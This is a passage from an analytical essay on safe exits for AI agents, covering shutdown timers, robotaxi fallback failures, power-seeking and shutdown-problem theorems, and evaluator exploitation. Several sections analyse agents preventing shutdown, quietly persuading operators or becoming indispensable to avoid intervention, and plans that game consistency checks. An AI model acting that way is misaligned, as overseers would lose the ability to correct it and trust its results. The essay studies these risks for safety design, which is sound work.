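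### Exits set by time or scope

The methods described so far depend on the agent's predictions. Designers can also set an exit in advance by limiting how long the agent works or how much it does.

In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to work within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which sets the sub-goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must pause for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent takes no action until someone confirms a new scope. An agent that delegates work must make sure that its subagents, and their subagents, keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. The principles on scope date from September 2025. The summaries of later revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, most recently from August 2026, mention no change to the timer. The rule describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that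 its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

Despite its name, the timer pauses the agent, which can resume with a new scope. It works even when the agent has misjudged the situation, because the clock does not depend on the agent's estimate of risk. For the same reason, it may run out at a bad moment. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes to swap two sets of tables, cannot safely stop halfway, and would need another five minutes to reverse the swap. If it begins with eight minutes left, time will run out during the swap. It should begin only with at least fifteen minutes left, so that it can also reverse the swap if something goes wrong. The planner's model must include the timer, or the agent will not allow for this extra time.

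Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions that an agent takes without a human. He argues that people can always count actions, but in a complex, open-ended environment they may be unable to define or observe the states that many safety methods use to judge an action. In its simplest form, his rule allows *T* consecutive actions if people already know that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions has very low risk. Regulators could then raise the limit gradually as evidence accumulates.

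Osogami assumes that each single action is harmless under normal conditions, because developers can identify harmful actions and exclude them. He is mainly concerned with human extinction and global catastrophe, which would probably take many steps. The assumption is much weaker for a company's data, because an agent with general access to a server can destroy a database with one command. A limit of 1,000 actions, or even ten, would not prevent that. Limits on scope are better suited to long runs in which small effects build up. Guarding against single destructive commands requires checking the state.

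The EU AI Act's stop procedure for high-risk systems is an exit that a human triggers, for example with a button, and it must halt the system in a safe state. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, the provider builds the procedure into the system before sale where technically feasible, or else identifies measures for the organisation using the system to put in place. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

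Read strictly, the requirement is close to Yudkowsky's condition. A person may press the button at any time, so the system needs a route to a safe state from every point in its plan. The wording allows that route to take time, since the procedure only has to let the system "come to a halt". It doesn't require the system to use the exit on its own initiative, so a system could comply and still run an erase command that nobody had time to interrupt.

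### When stopping does the harm

One objection to this approach is that no fallback is safe everywhere. Braking is usually safe for a car, but not on a railway crossing. Even doing nothing has different effects in different systems. A car that receives no new commands, for example, keeps rolling.

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints forbid actions and do not require Claude to bring anything about, so Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing, which is a null action. The constitution adds that refusal is not automatically safe in other respects, and that failing to help has real downsides. OpenAI likewise tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict.

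A null action can thus guarantee that an agent breaks no prohibition, but not that the outcome is good. If the agent migrating the shop's website has taken it offline to switch servers, refusing to run the next command breaks no rule but leaves the shop closed.

The algorithm described earlier only needs a fallback that works from each state the agent actually reaches, not one that is safe everywhere. This weaker requirement answers part of the objection. However, the agent may misjudge which state it is in, and a supposedly safe state may be safe only under conditions that the designers left out of the model. Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco illustrate these problems.

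On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, dragged her about 20 feet.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second before it moved off again, so the remote staff, who connected while it was already pulling over, had no time to assess the situation. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, and the taxi carried out its fallback much as its designers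 had intended.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software chose between two fallbacks, pulling over and staying put, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. Staying put was available and would have been the right choice. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the collision detection so that the taxi would have stayed put in this collision.

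A planner could have allowed for such a misclassification. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 5 to staying in the lane, because that blocks traffic and risks another collision. Pulling over has a penalty of 1 if nobody is under the car and 1,000 if somebody is. If *q* is the probability that somebody is under the car, pulling over has an expected penalty of 1 + 999*q*, which is below 5 only if *q* is less than about 0.4%. The taxi had just hit something and had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, so it had no basis for assuming that *q* was that low. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving.

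The power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action, caused a different kind of failure. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a taxi sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

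Such a system can fail quickly. As a rough example, suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and a power cut raises the number arriving each minute from the usual 5 to 40. The queue then grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 30 minutes to reach the front. Waiting a few seconds at a dark junction is a sensible fallback for a single car, but not when hundreds of cars do it at the same time, because they share the same staff and streets.

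Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular vehicles first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen taxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. Agents are most likely to need a fallback in such emergencies, but one that relies on a phone connection is least dependable then.

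### Choosing the fallback by state

Designers therefore have to match fallbacks to states, and the two incidents suggest what information they need to do so. The Cruise taxi needed a better estimate of what was around and beneath it. Waymo's taxis needed information that the fault was regional, since a city-wide power cut calls for a different response from a single broken traffic light. Waymo has begun giving its fleet information about power cuts so that the taxis can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. During the emergency, it also changed the fallback for the whole fleet, instructing the taxis to pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves.

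Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for Waymo's taxis in the power cut but a terrible one for the Cruise taxi with a person underneath. Designers limited to a single fallback for both situations would have to accept harm in one of them.

When an agent cannot tell which state it is in, it should prefer a fallback that is tolerable in all the likely states, even if it is the best in none of them. Staying in the lane after a collision is one example. An agent that asks for help also needs something acceptable to do until the answer comes, and Plaut suggests either doing nothing or following a fallback policy. Given the Waymo backlog, this interim behaviour should still be acceptable if the answer takes half an hour, so a taxi that might wait that long should first leave the junction.

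A fallback also needs its own safe exit. The Cruise taxi stopped after about 20 feet because its software detected a slipping wheel and entered a degraded mode that brought the car gradually to a halt. The software never detected that the taxi was dragging a person. Without the wheel-slip check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Each added fallback gives the agent another choice to get wrong. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably. A few fallbacks with conditions that are easy to check may therefore be safer than a long list of finely tuned ones.

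The migrating agent could manage with three safe exits. If it has to abandon the plan before switching the website to the new server, it deletes its copies and stops. After the switch but before it erases the old database, it copies the new orders back and returns the website to the old server. Once the old database is erased, it leaves the new server running, changes nothing more and calls the staff. Shutting everything down would be harmless before the switch, but after the old database is erased it would take the shop offline.

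## Why many goals rank shutdown below continuing

The migrating agent can have a safe exit at every point in its plan and still prefer not to use it. Several theorems suggest that agents with most goals, or most useful goals, will often prefer to keep running. These theorems start from different assumptions, and people often draw stronger conclusions from them than the proofs support.

### Counting goals

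In a toy environment, an agent can either shut down or go to a hub. From the hub it can move to any of *k* other states, such as tuning the new database or writing its documentation, and it then stays there permanently. The "off" state is also permanent. The agent doesn't discount the future, so it ignores the single step in the hub and compares only the permanent states.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in shutdown or in one of *k* other states, and every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each of these *k* + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best for 1/(*k* + 1) of reward functions. That is 25% when *k* = 3 and 10% when *k* = 9.

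In this calculation, shutdown is as likely to be best as any of the three other states, since each of the four is best for 25% of reward functions. The agent usually goes to the hub because it can reach three of the four states from there.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the *power* of a state as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If the rewards in the toy environment are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The hub's power is *k*/(*k* + 1), the average of the best of *k* draws. This is 0.75 with three states and 0.9 with nine.

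Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified form of the theorem. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent receives a reward that depends on its current state. The theorem then has two conditions:

- The futures open to the agent after continuing include a copy of every future open to it after shutting down. A copy is the same schedule of visits with some pairs of states swapped.
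- The agent cannot reach the states that follow either action by taking some third action instead.

If both conditions hold, continuing is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down for "most" reward functions, at any discount rate. The toy environment meets these conditions if the agent can also stay in the hub. Swapping the labels "hub" and "off" turns "off for ever" into "hub for ever", which is one of the futures still available if the agent continues. Turner and colleagues have a separate result for agents that do not discount, such as the one in the original example.

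"Most" refers to a count of rearrangements. Suppose the four permanent states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, six give the 4 to "off" and 18 give it to another state. The theorem is that, for any such list of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour continuing as favour shutdown. The full definition applies the same comparison to probability distributions over reward functions. The theorem does not require rewards to be independent, but it does not give the probability that a real agent has a particular arrangement. Turning "18 out of 24" into "a 75% chance" requires assuming that all 24 are equally likely.

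### Other ways of choosing

The same tendency appears in agents that do not maximise expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to decision rules they call *parametrically retargetable*. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, these are rules whose objective can be changed across a family of goals by adjusting parameters, and the conclusion is still about tendencies across that family, not any particular agent.

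The 24 arrangements show why the rule matters so little. Averaged over them, an agent that picks at random among the permanent states with a reward of at least 3 picks "off" 25% of the time, because each reward falls on each state equally often. The same is true of an agent that makes a random choice one time in ten and otherwise picks the best state, and of an agent that always picks the worst state. The result fails for a rule that ignores the rewards, such as "always shut down", because rearranging the rewards does not change what the agent picks.

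The counting argument is therefore a poor reason to blame expected-utility maximisation for the neglect of fallbacks. It also does not address mistaken estimates. An agent that avoids shutdown because its reward function favours another state is choosing shutdown too rarely only if its designers would prefer it to stop, and often they would not.

### What the count leaves out

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it, mainly the argument that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can avoid shutdown without doing that. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Like money, power in the theorem's sense is harmless by itself, since an agent with more of it is only better able to achieve its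 goals, which might include saving whales.

This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim about shutdown, but two of Thorstad's other objections do. In one, he imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the toy environment with three other states, a Dreamland of nine states would contain the best state for 9/12 of reward functions. This would raise the share of goals that favour going dormant from 25% to 75%, although nothing useful about the agent or the world would have changed.

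If defenders of the theorem accept this result, designers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the dormant states about equally, so nine of them count for no more than one. This reply seems right, and it implies that counting states is informative only if the states differ in ways likely to matter to the agent's goals. States of the outside world probably differ more in this way than kinds of dormancy do, which would restore the original result. But that is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need very few such assumptions.

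Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged goals may not be ones the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another value function, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber, or that he would have come closer if more crimes had been available. Training, like upbringing, makes some value functions far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues do not model training, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much more likely. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly address this by counting only goals compatible with training.

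Even without training, the answer depends on how we draw goals at random. Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2025), which Thorstad and Clark both discuss, finds some bias towards choices that leave more options for later. Gallow still concludes that we should not consider a randomly chosen agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. The 10% in the toy environment therefore should not be taken as an estimate for real agents.

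### From a preference to an action

Thornley asks what an agent will do about its shutdown button if it already prefers one outcome to the other, rather than drawing goals at random. The agent has three options. *Leave* lets humans control the button, *Prevent* makes a press less likely, and *Cause* makes it more likely. The choice has no other effects in this first version.

His first theorem makes six assumptions:

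1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
3. It does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same.
4. It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes that it likes equally.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
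6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it wants a higher chance of the better one.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably choose *Prevent* if it prefers to keep running and *Cause* if it prefers shutdown. The table shows why for the migrating agent. A safe stop is worth 0, while continuing is worth 5.8 at a 2% risk of destroying the data and −11 at a 10% risk, so the agent prefers to continue at the lower risk and stop at the higher one.

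| Action | Chance of a press | Value at 2% risk | Value at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prevent* | 20% | 4.64 | −8.8 |
| *Leave* | 50% | 2.9 | −5.5 |
| *Cause* | 80% | 1.16 | −2.2 |

*Leave* always falls between the other two, so it is never the best action unless the agent values continuing and stopping equally, which happens here only at the threshold of about 4.8%. The table uses expected utilities, but the proof does not depend on them. Thornley's assumptions cover more than expected-utility maximisers, which again suggests that maximisation is not the main cause.

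### Discrimination and patience

An agent with no preference about the button would leave it alone, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. The theorem keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It must then prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run, and a long run with 3 facts to that short run. For each short run, there can therefore be at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, so the agent is indifferent in at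 most six and has a preference in at least 30. By the first theorem, it will try to influence the button in situations where the button decides between two runs and the agent prefers one of them.

The more finely an agent distinguishes good work from bad, the more such preferences it has. One way around the theorem is to train agents whose preferences violate completeness, so they can be neutral about how long a run lasts without being indifferent between different lengths.

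Interfering with a button normally takes time and resources, but Thornley's third theorem shows that this won't always deter an agent. He calls an agent *patient* in a given case if it will accept less utility at an earlier step to get more at a later one. He shows that in each such case, an agent with complete and transitive preferences will also give up utility early on either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one.

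Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up the 50 facts at the first step if doing so keeps it running for a second.

How many facts the agent will give up to stay on depends on its patience. If it multiplies the value of the second step by 0.9, the 101 facts are worth about 91 now, so it will give up as many as 90. If it multiplies by 0.3, it will give up at most 30. Designers could make interference less attractive by training the agent to care less about later steps, but Thornley points out that this also makes the agent less useful.

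Heavily discounting later values would also weaken the agent's other fallbacks. Taking the snapshot in the migration lowers the agent's expected value by 1 now but, given a 5% chance of a forced stop, raises it by 2.4 later. An agent that multiplied later values by 0.3 would count that gain as only 0.72 and skip the snapshot. It would resist shutdown less, but a shutdown would be more likely to leave the migration in a bad state.

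The theorem shows that the agent would give up something to interfere, but interfering may require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. If people can ensure that it does, the agent's preference does no harm. This is harder with more patient agents, and with more capable ones, which may find ways to interfere that require less sacrifice.

### What a request changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad replies to Thornley, arguing that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request could likewise change an agent's choice.

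It could change the agent's beliefs, because people who ask an agent to stop often have a reason. Suppose the migrating agent puts the risk to the data at 2%. Its operators ask it to stop in 60% of the cases where the data are in danger and in 3% of the cases where they are not. After a request, the probability of danger is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 29%.

Continuing is now worth about −51, so the agent prefers shutting down and has no reason to hinder its operators. All of Thornley's assumptions can still hold, because the request has changed the preference that Thornley takes as given.

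This depends on how informative the request is. If the operators also stop 30% of safe migrations, perhaps to save money, the probability of danger rises only to about 4%, and the agent still prefers to continue. The agent would prefer to stop only if a request were at least 2.45 times as likely when the data are in danger as when they are not.

Whether the agent stops also depends on its utilities. An agent that values lost data at −20 has a threshold of 33%, so even the informative request, which raises the estimate to 29%, would not stop it. Learning that humans see a danger helps only if the agent considers that danger about as bad as they do.

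Thorstad also argues that a request changes the history the agent cares about. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may be indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. Once someone has asked it to shut down, it is no longer indifferent, so it violates the third assumption and the theorem no longer applies. In the table, *Prevent* beats *Leave* by 1.74 at a 2% risk, so an agent that counts defying a request as a loss of 2 leaves the button alone.

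Thornley had already considered agents with an aversion to manipulating the shutdown button, and the best available reply is his concern that the aversion might be too narrow. Developers can train an agent not to block one person's access to the button, but it could still hide its behaviour, mislead people about the need to press the button, build a decoy or enlist other agents. Nobody can yet tell whether such training has produced a general aversion to manipulation or only aversions to particular kinds of it.

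The aversion might instead be too weak. A loss of 2 is enough to deter the agent from choosing *Prevent* when continuing is worth 5.8. But if the agent later finds an opportunity worth 100, *Prevent* beats *Leave* by 30 despite the same aversion. Training would not have revealed this if no such opportunity arose during it.

Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this aversion only if agents were otherwise disposed to resist requests and cause catastrophes. He thinks Thornley has argued only for the much weaker claim that agents will not always do what people want. An agent can be imperfect without being so indifferent to people that it continues after an emphatic warning of disaster.

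Clark offers a different reply, which concerns agents that do care about people. If such an agent regards its goal and its competence in pursuing it as settled, it sees no corrective value in being overruled, so it does not treat a request as a sign that anything is wrong. In the migration, if the agent initially puts the risk at 0.01%, the informative request raises its estimate only to about 0.2%, and continuing is still worth about 9.6.

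A concern for human welfare would stop this agent from harming its operators, but not from making them less likely to intervene. It could do that gently, by persuading them or becoming indispensable. Clark notes that his argument does not cover agents that are uncertain about their objectives, for which deferring to people can be the better choice, and that researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. He therefore identifies a kind of agent that Thorstad's reply does not cover, but does not show that developers are likely to build one.

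Thornley has proved that certain preferences lead to interference, so an agent that never interferes must violate at least one of his assumptions, but he has not shown that trained agents satisfy them all. Thorstad has shown that an agent with ordinary concern for people might prefer to continue and still not resist a request to shut down, and that an argument for catastrophe needs further premises about what agents believe and value. His reply does not establish that training reliably produces this concern or address the trade-off between patience and shutdownability.

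### When termination limits the agent's losses

In all these arguments, the agent weighs shutdown as an outcome. The prospect of forced termination can also change how much risk it takes while running. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the run ends and the agent earns nothing more, but it also escapes any loss beyond the budget it had left.

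One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If this runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can choose between three kinds of answer:

- Asking for more detail always earns 1.
- A moderate answer earns 10 with a probability of 90% and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- A very detailed answer earns 10 with a probability of 95% and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

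The moderate answer is best on average. But suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give. It can lose no more than 10, so the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the assistant, and the detailed one is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The assistant therefore gives the detailed answer. The user would have been better off with the moderate one, because the user bears the whole loss of 100 if the detailed answer goes wrong.

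When the assistant still has many answers to give, the same low budget makes it cautious instead. Termination would now end all its future rewards, so it keeps asking for more detail, although this earns much less per answer. With a large enough budget, it can ignore the risk of termination and give the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that agents with small budgets take too many risks when little time remains and tend to be too cautious when much remains. This can happen even if their designers gave them no preference for risk or survival.

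Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a small gambling problem. A model started with $1 and each round could take a certain $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The game ended if it ran out of money. Over three rounds, starting with the coin gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the certain dollar. In this version, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3) chose the coin when allowed to reason at length, and the certain dollar when told to reason as little as possible. The two non-reasoning models chose the certain dollar. Over ten rounds, all five models chose the certain dollar. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this only as a qualitative check, and the models are now old, but it suggests that better reasoning can make this kind of risk-taking more likely. The proofs assume a single resource and an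 agent that knows all the probabilities.

The same effect could make the migrating agent underuse its safe stop. Suppose its operators end the run as soon as it destroys the data, so it never registers a loss of more than 10. If *p* is the chance of destruction, continuing is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p* to the agent. It therefore continues until the risk reaches 50%, while its designers, who bear the full loss of 200, want it to stop once the risk reaches 4.8%.

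Raising the loss to 2,000 would leave the agent's threshold at 50%, because the run would still end at a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designers have to reward an alternative whose possible outcomes do not overlap with those of the risky action. If a safe stop earned the agent 9 instead of 0, it would stop once the risk passed 5%. But it would then gain only 1 more by finishing, so any migration that took more effort than that would no longer be worth starting.

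## Estimation error and the choice to abstain

The agents in the previous section avoid stopping because of what they value or what they stand to lose. A planner with the right utilities can still neglect its fallback, because it has to choose by estimates and the plan with the highest estimate is usually one it has overestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three projects that are each truly worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the project with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

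The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because errors then seldom change which project ranks first. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their published numbers for this effect after finding a mistake in their simulation, but the new numbers showed the same pattern.

If the analyst also has a safe option that certainly pays 0.5, that option is always the best choice, but the analyst takes it only when all three estimates fall below 0.5, which happens 33% of the time. The analyst may overestimate any of the projects but not the safe option, whose value is already known. Fallbacks are often like this safe option, since designers tend to know much more about what stopping does than about what a new plan will do.

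### Ten plans and a fallback

Suppose an agent has ten plans and a fallback worth 0. The plans' true values come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about one plan in six is better than the fallback. The agent estimates each plan's value with an independent error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

Consider first a planner that trusts its estimates. Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

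1. The variances of the true values and the errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5. The estimates therefore have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.
2. Any one estimate falls below 0 with probability Φ(1/2.24) ≈ 0.673.
3. The planner takes the fallback only if all ten do, which has a probability of 0.673¹⁰ ≈ 0.019, or about 2%.
4. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages −1 + 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 2.4.
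5. True values account for only one fifth of the variance in the estimates, so on average only a fifth of the top plan's lead over the mean is real. Its true value averages −1 + 3.44/5 ≈ −0.3.

The planner expects about 2.4 and gets about −0.3. It would do better to take the fallback every time without looking at the plans.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods. In this example, that means applying step 5 to every plan. If a plan's estimate is *x*, its expected true value is

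−1 + (*x* + 1)/5.

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the *prior*, which is what the agent believed about such plans before estimating this one. The result is above 0 only if *x* is above 4. An estimate falls below 4 with probability Φ(5/2.24) ≈ 0.987. All ten do so about 88% of the time, and a planner that shrinks its estimates then takes the fallback. In the other 12% of cases, the plan it chooses is worth about 0.16 on average.

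Because the plans in this example share one prior and one size of error, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. It affects only the comparison with the fallback. The threshold of 4 also stays the same however many plans the agent considers, although the results change:

| | Ten plans | 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the top plan | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Its average true value | −0.3 | 0.1 |
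| Fallback taken, trusting the estimates | 2% | almost never |
| Fallback taken, shrinking the estimates | 88% | 28% |

With 100 plans, the chosen plan falls further short of its estimate but is a better plan, because a wider search finds more good plans as well as more overestimated ones. The optimizer's curse is this overestimation, and it leads to bad decisions when the agent compares the inflated estimate with an uninflated one, such as the value of a fallback.

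Agents neglect fallbacks here because they rely on uncorrected estimates, not because they maximise expected utility. The expected utility of a plan is its average value given everything the agent knows, including how noisy its estimates are. For a plan with an estimate of 3, that average is −0.2, so a planner that carries out this plan is not maximising expected utility. The planner that shrinks its estimates does maximise expected utility, and it takes the fallback 88% of the time.

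In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten plans is truly better than stopping. An agent with perfect estimates would therefore take the fallback only 18% of the time, compared with 88% for the shrinking planner, and would gain almost 0.6 on average instead of 0.02. Most of the shrinking planner's stopping is due to its uncertainty about which plans are good, which is why an easy test, or a human who knows more, can help so much.

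### Wrong priors

How well shrinkage works depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are about its plans and its errors. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that its plans are worth 1 on average. It then corrects an estimate *x* to 1 + (*x* − 1)/5, which is above 0 whenever *x* is above −4, so it almost never takes the fallback. This is worse than using no correction. If the agent has the right prior but puts the standard deviation of its errors at 1 instead of 2, it shrinks estimates by only half. Its threshold drops from 4 to 1, and it takes the fallback 13% of the time.

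A prior that is too pessimistic has the opposite effect. An agent that expects plans to average −3 will act only on estimates above 12, so it will almost never do anything.

The agent can try to learn the prior from the estimates themselves, as in the *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis that Smith and Winkler used. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a paper, published the year after Smith and Winkler's, that approached the same problem in the same way. With only ten plans, however, the agent can learn little about the prior. The average of the ten estimates locates the prior mean to within about 0.7. To estimate the variance of the true values, the agent has to subtract 4, the variance due to error, from the variance of the estimates. The correct result is 1, but the variance of ten estimates has a standard error of about 2.4.

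A better source is a record of how earlier plans turned out compared with their estimates. But this record lacks outcomes that matter for deciding when to stop, because when the agent takes the fallback, it never learns how the plan it rejected would have turned out.

### Plans that exploit their evaluator

The calculation also assumed that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. An evaluator, the part of the planner that scores plans, may have flaws that break this assumption. In the database migration, it might award points for every table that passes a consistency check. A plan that replaces the tables with empty ones would pass every check.

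Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits such a flaw. The evaluator scores it at 50, but its true value is −200. An agent that considers ten plans will encounter one about 0.1% of the time. An agent that searches 10,000 plans will find at least one 63% of the time, and will choose it because all other plans score far below 50. Shrinkage as described above does not help, because it reduces 50 to 9.2, which still beats the fallback.

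A planner could notice that a score of 50 is almost 23 standard deviations above the mean and conclude that the evaluation must be flawed. To do this, the planner needs a model of errors that includes exploits. The check also catches only crude exploits, since a plan that exploits a flaw to score 8 would not look suspicious in a large search.

Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, argues that the problem lies in the agent's design. If an agent's aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, a plan that fools the evaluator fully achieves that aim, and more intelligence makes the agent better at finding such plans. He contrasts this with an agent that cares about the thing itself, here the data, and uses evaluations only as a means. That agent has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its evaluations, because they would not protect the data.

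The argument explains why an agent might seek out errors, but an agent can also find them by accident. One that cares about the data and honestly searches 10,000 plans will still meet the flawed score in most searches, so it needs a way to recognise that score. Under Turner's proposal, the agent, unlike a pure score-maximiser, has a reason to check a surprising score or search less widely. The proposal does not cover how designers could instil that concern for the data.

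### Pessimism over plausible models

An agent that is unsure of its estimates can follow a cautious decision rule instead of correcting them. Under one such rule, the agent judges each action by its worst result under any model of the world it still considers plausible.

Suppose the migrating agent has three models of its next command. Under these models, the chance that the command destroys the data is 1%, 3% and 20%, and the agent gives the models probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. The average chance of destruction is 2.65%, which makes continuing worth about 4.4, so an ordinary planner continues. A pessimistic planner stops, because continuing is worth −32 under the 20% model.

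*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose degree of pessimism is adjustable. The agent adds models in order of probability until their combined probability passes a chosen level, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. At a level of 90%, the migrating agent would include only two models. Continuing has a value of 3.7 under the worse of the two, so the agent would continue. At 99%, it would also include the third model and would choose to stop.

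Their agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. Given an assumption about its set of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. In the long run, its performance at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

Pessimism has drawbacks even when it works. If the migrating agent's beliefs are accurate, stopping gives up 4.4 on average. A highly pessimistic agent does very little, because it can find a plausible model in which almost any action ends badly. The agent in the proofs is also an idealisation that no computer could run in full.

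The rule selects the option with the mildest worst case, which is not always stopping. If one of the plausible models puts the damage from stopping midway at 50, the worst case is −50 for stopping and −32 for going on, so the pessimistic agent goes on. The fallback has the mildest worst case only if designers have made it reliably harmless.

### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes limiting how hard the agent optimises. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions that designers consider fairly safe, such as plans human engineers would write. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, for example the top 1%.

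Choosing from the top fraction *q* of plans makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of picking a plan at random from the base distribution, no matter how the agent's evaluator goes wrong. This bound also applies to kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure.

If one plan in 10,000 exploits the evaluator, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a 1% chance of picking an exploit, because exploits all rank in the top 1%. Its expected loss from exploits is 2. The maximiser that searched 10,000 plans would have an expected loss of about 126 from exploits alone.

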